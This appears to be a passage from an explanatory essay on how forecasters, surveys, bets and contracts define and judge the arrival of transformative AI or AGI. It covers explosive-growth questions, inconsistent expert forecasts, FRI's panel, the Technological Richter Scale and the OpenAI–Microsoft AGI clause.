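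Passing a test in a laboratory doesn't by itself change the lasting pattern of an economy, so it can cause a transition but isn't the transition itself. Some capable technologies have less effect than their abilities suggest. France has generated most of its electricity from nuclear reactors for decades, so the technology can power a large economy. But the world gets only about a tenth of its electricity that way, because of cost, politics and fear of accidents. A threshold based on what reactors could do would have put a nuclear transition in the 1980s, even though most countries never went through one.

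According to the summary of the test, Mann replies to this kind of objection that the exact threshold matters less than whether AI is causing huge increases in GDP and changes in society. He also names world growth above about 10% a year as a sign of transformative AI. He concedes a good deal here, because AI might pass the test for half of all jobs while growth stayed at 3%, which would meet one of his signs but not the other.

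AI's abilities and their effects are hardest to separate in AI research, because the company that builds a model is also its first user and doesn't need to find customers or wait for other firms to reorganise. AI that speeds up research can also help build better AI, which speeds up research further. If AI took six months to make what used to be a year's progress, then three months for the next step of the same size, and each later step took half as long as the one before, any number of steps would fit into a single year. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation of the current acceleration leads to superintelligence within about a year. Harder problems or a shortage of computing power could break the pattern, though METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

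The threshold for AI research is therefore more useful for warning of Kokotajlo's point of no return than for dating an economic transformation. A few companies could pass it while hospitals, building sites and economic growth had changed little from the year before.

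## Expert judgement and forecasting questions

Whichever measure people choose, someone has to decide when it has crossed the threshold. People who write forecasting questions do this regularly. Besides an operational criterion, they need a deadline and someone with the authority to announce the answer. Even professionally written questions often end in disputes or cancellation.

### The small print of one question

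The Manifold question on explosive growth, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, has more detailed rules than most.

| Part of the rules | What they specify | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The combined gross national product of all countries, after inflation | How to convert currencies |
| Value | More than 130% of the highest total for any earlier year | Nothing important |
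| Sources | The World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the United Nations or another highly credible institution | What to do if they disagree |
| Deadline | Any year before 2035 | Whether figures published in 2035 count |
| Who decides | The question's author, who may exclude unreliable sources | What makes a source unreliable |

The method of currency conversion would matter if one country grew much faster than the rest. Suppose the United States produces 26% of world output at market exchange rates, but 15% after adjusting for differences in price levels. If American output rose by 120% in a year and everyone else's by 3%, world output would grow by about 33% on the first basis and 21% on the second. If a question's growth threshold fell between those figures, its answer would depend on the conversion used.

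The deadline is also ambiguous. One rule counts growth in any year before 2035, but another makes the answer no if nobody has recorded such growth before 2035. Statisticians publish a year's total in the following year, so explosive growth in 2034 could support either answer.

The rules do not mention revisions. If the World Bank first put output in 2033 at 131% of its earlier peak and later cut the figure to 128%, the author would have to choose between the two figures. The wording favours yes, because a report from any one of the institutions is enough, but the author could reasonably call the first figure unreliable.

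Other question writers have closed this gap. *Will world GDP growth be 3.0% in 2026?* uses the IMF's first estimate published after the year ends, regardless of later revisions. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest level up to a year earlier. At these odds, MacAskill's side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks it has more than a 20% chance of winning.

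The terms specify a single official series. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the statisticians' third estimate. Otherwise the bet settles as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter, and later revisions don't reopen it. This slightly favours MacAskill's side, which would win if a first figure of 16% were later revised to 12%, or if 12% were revised to 16% before the deadline. The terms count only humans as population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. A neutral arbiter decides any dispute, but the parties have not yet chosen one.

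*Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* requires AI to be the cause, unlike the bet and the Manifold question. Whoever settles it is supposed to wait for an analysis by a body such as the OECD or for a consensus among economists. The causal condition excludes some false alarms, such as Ireland's GDP rising by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved assets there. But economists don't yet agree on how much AI has added to American productivity growth, so a consensus might take years to form.

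### Two definitions, seventy years apart

AI researchers have given very different dates for nearly the same event. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. In autumn 2023 they asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

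Taken literally, the answers can't both be right. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Both questions were about whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The survey assigned questions at random, so a difference between the two groups is unlikely to explain the 69-year gap. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than 60 years.

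Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about occupations and tasks differed. People who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have included adoption in their estimates, despite the instructions.

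The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Some respondents gave the year by which the chance of success would reach 50%, and their combined answer for tasks was 17 years away. Others gave the chance of success by fixed years, which implied a wait of 34 years. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that researchers must also choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

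These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. The respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, but AI models were settling open problems within three years.

A small change in the threshold can affect forecasts as much as a change of wording. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecast was 25 years for AI that could automate 90% of paid human tasks and 50 years for 99%. The median respondent also thought that AI could already automate 21.5% of tasks, at a time when the best language models could barely write a coherent page. People who disagree about how much AI can already automate will also disagree about when it has reached a threshold of 50%.

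### Forecasts that contradict each other

These problems also affect professional forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, ran a four-month tournament in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that the superforecasters gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, but less than a 3% chance that world output would exceed its previous peak by 15% in any year by then.

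A person could believe both, since very capable AI might not raise measured growth. But together the figures imply that even if Bostrom affirmed AGI, the chance of 15% growth would be at most about 4%. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) gives a 58% chance of growth at twice that rate within 15 years of human-level AI. Careful people can hold almost opposite views of what AGI would do to output, so agreeing that it had arrived wouldn't settle whether it was about to transform the economy.

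A survey after the tournament asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year in which world output exceeds 115% of its previous peak. It also asked about the same growth by 2100, without the label. Respondents contradicted themselves by giving the 2070 question a higher probability, although any such growth by 2070 would also count by 2100.

| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same growth by 2100 |
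|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| Experts on AI | 15% | 5% |

An event can't be less likely to happen by a given date than by a date thirty years earlier. Perhaps people saw the words "transformative AI" and answered a question about impressive machines, even though the definition was printed underneath.

Metaculus forecasts conflict in a similar way. On a question listed beside Barnett's *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* (2020), the median forecast for the fastest world growth in any year this century is 11.2%. Yet in October 2025 the site's median date for growth of 30% was January 2055. Different people answered the two questions, and some of the forecasts may be old. By February 2026, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, the date for 30% growth had moved later, to October 2059, while the date for "transformative AI"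 had moved earlier, to May 2040. The gap between them grew from under 13 years to more than 19.

Different groups of forecasters also disagree about the same event. In July 2025, traders on a version of the Manifold question with a deadline of 2043 put the chance at 45%. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 50% only for a deadline of 2055.

### The newest panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs a monthly survey, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and others. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth round, held in April and May 2026.

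The panel's question about AGI is unusual because it is settled by the panel's own opinion: how likely is it that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists? AGI here means an AI system on sale that can beat a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour would cost.

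The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the medians gives an overall chance of only about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% some time after 2050. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median date of 2047.

It is also unclear who would vote, because the question runs for more than seventy years and Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a project lasting three years. Panelists in 2050 may have a quite different idea of what counts as outperforming a professional.

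An earlier question shows how easily a vote and a belief get mixed up. FRI reported in 2025 that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. As titotal explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the survey had actually asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel would pick "rapid" 90% of the time if it happened and 20% of the time if it didn't. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then

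0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 36%

The share of panelists is yet another quantity. The question described the scenarios over several pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. FRI corrected its report but defended the format, because nobody can score a forecast about "rapid progress" unless someone eventually judges whether it happened. The critic accepted this and suggested asking people both what they believe and how they expect the panel to vote.

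*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that the question offered only three scenarios. Even the slowest had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030, so no option matched the view of anyone who expected slower progress.

Panels do better when they predict a number that will be known soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for tests of AI research skill were mostly close. But AI has progressed faster than some forecasts predicted. In the spring of 2026, FRI's experts expected the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. Neither result is much evidence of how well the same people can judge a transformation, because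 there is no score to check their judgement against.

### Ranking AI beside electricity

FRI also asks people to compare AI with earlier inventions on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver proposed in his book *On the Edge*. Like the earthquake scale, it is logarithmic, so an invention at level 8 has ten times the force of one at level 7. Silver also supposes that inventions become about ten times rarer at each higher level. The table gives the 2026 survey's average probabilities that AI will have reached each level by 2040. The bottom row gives the remaining probability.

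| Level | Meaning | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Farming, the printing press | 24% | 23% |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars, the internet | 35% | 34% |
| 7 or lower | Technology of the decade, or less | Credit cards, social media | 30% | 34.5% |

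Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI is closest to level 9, which experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching by 2040. They seem to have given only about a 20% chance that the panel would agree by 2039 that AGI existed. The first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, many experts apparently think AI could have as much impact as farming without meeting the panel's demanding definition of AGI.

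An average level can mislead because the scale is logarithmic. Among experts who answered both in 2025 and in 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, which sounds like "about as important as electricity". But if an invention at level 8 has a force of 1, the experts' probabilities imply an expected force of

0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 ≈ 14

which corresponds to a level of about 9.1. Most of it comes from the 11% chance of level 10.

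To answer, respondents must judge how much electricity changed the world, how much AI will have changed it by 2040, and how to compare such different technologies. Their judgements are not very consistent. Over nine months, 26% of participants moved their forecast by more than one level, which means a more than tenfold change in force. FRI counts the other 74% as having stayed within one level, but their forecasts could still have changed quite a lot.

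People also disagree about how to rate past technologies. Silver put blockchain in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, thought this absurd and polled readers, who overwhelmingly ranked blockchain below several of Silver's level-6 inventions. Both writers also based ratings on what a technology could do rather than what it had done so far. Silver placed nuclear weapons at 9 for their potential to destroy humanity rather than their effect on daily life. Mowshowitz thought AI was already certain to reach 8 once people made full use of existing models, even if no better ones were built.

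Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether AGI will be transformative are mostly subjective disagreements about the history and future of technological change, not about the technology itself. The disagreement over microwaves fits this argument. Two people who agree on what AI can do may still rank it differently against electricity because one of them thinks electricity mattered less.

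The comparison is also biased against young technologies. Respondents know what electricity did over more than a century, whereas 2040 is less than twenty years after ChatGPT's release. In 1900, eighteen years after New York's first large power station opened, electricity ran lighting, streetcars and a few per cent of factory power. A panel ranking it then might well have chosen level 7.

### A verdict worth billions

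Under an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, a great deal of money once depended on a declaration that AGI had arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the idea to 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but this definition was too vague for a contract.

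A 2023 agreement reportedly replaced this with a financial threshold, under which AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The figure came from the investors' contracts and was not based on intelligence or the size of any economic change. Because the systems only had to be able to generate the profits, someone still had to judge a forecast of earnings.

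According to TechRepublic, only OpenAI's board could declare AGI. This was bad for Microsoft, because a declaration would have ended its rights to OpenAI's later technology. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. If the panel had confirmed AGI, OpenAI would have stopped paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which were otherwise due to expire in 2030. Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products until 2032 either way. OpenAI did not say in the announcement who would sit on the panel, how they would be chosen or what evidence they would use.

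The companies dropped this approach within six months. In February 2026 they said the contractual definition and process were unchanged. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or a panel, and Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect.

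OpenAI said the change would add certainty and simplicity. This is only one contract, and the companies were renegotiating much else at the time. Still, two companies with excellent lawyers and detailed knowledge of the technology tried a definition in words, a profit figure and a panel of experts before choosing a calendar date instead.

### When to rely on judges

Judges can use evidence that no statistical series contains. If an AI company kept its best system secret, or officials had quietly come to depend on AI advice they couldn't check, output and adoption figures might look normal. A panel with access to documents and staff could notice. METR, for example, learned things about Anthropic's research that outsiders could not have worked out from public models. Judges can also disregard a misleading number, such as Ireland's 2015 GDP growth, which came largely from multinationals moving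 assets there.

Unlike the recession committee, a panel on transformative AI would have very few past cases to learn from, and its standards could shift as abilities become familiar. In FRI's 2022 tournament, one question described an advanced AI as a single system that could pass a two-hour conversation test against a determined judge, answer expert questions, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn an old Atari game from 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date for such a system was 2060. AI models now solve interview problems routinely, and few people would treat that as a sign of a new era. FRI's newer definition partly prevents this shift by comparing AI with professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard would stay the same even if workers later became twice as productive with AI's help.

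Judges may also have a stake in the verdict. OpenAI's board stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. Academics who have predicted AGI by 2030, or called the idea hype, have reputations to protect. Members of FRI's panel forecast the result of their own vote, although a single vote among hundreds could rarely decide it. A neutral arbiter is a sensible precaution for the growth bet, but the two sides would find it easier to agree on one now than when $240,000 depends on a disputed figure.

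A panel could test its judgement before anyone relied on it. Its members could read what people knew at the time about several past technologies, with names and dates removed where possible, and say which would transform the economy. Electricity in 1900 and nuclear power in 1970 would be a good pair, because an observer impressed by what the machines could do might easily have said yes to both.
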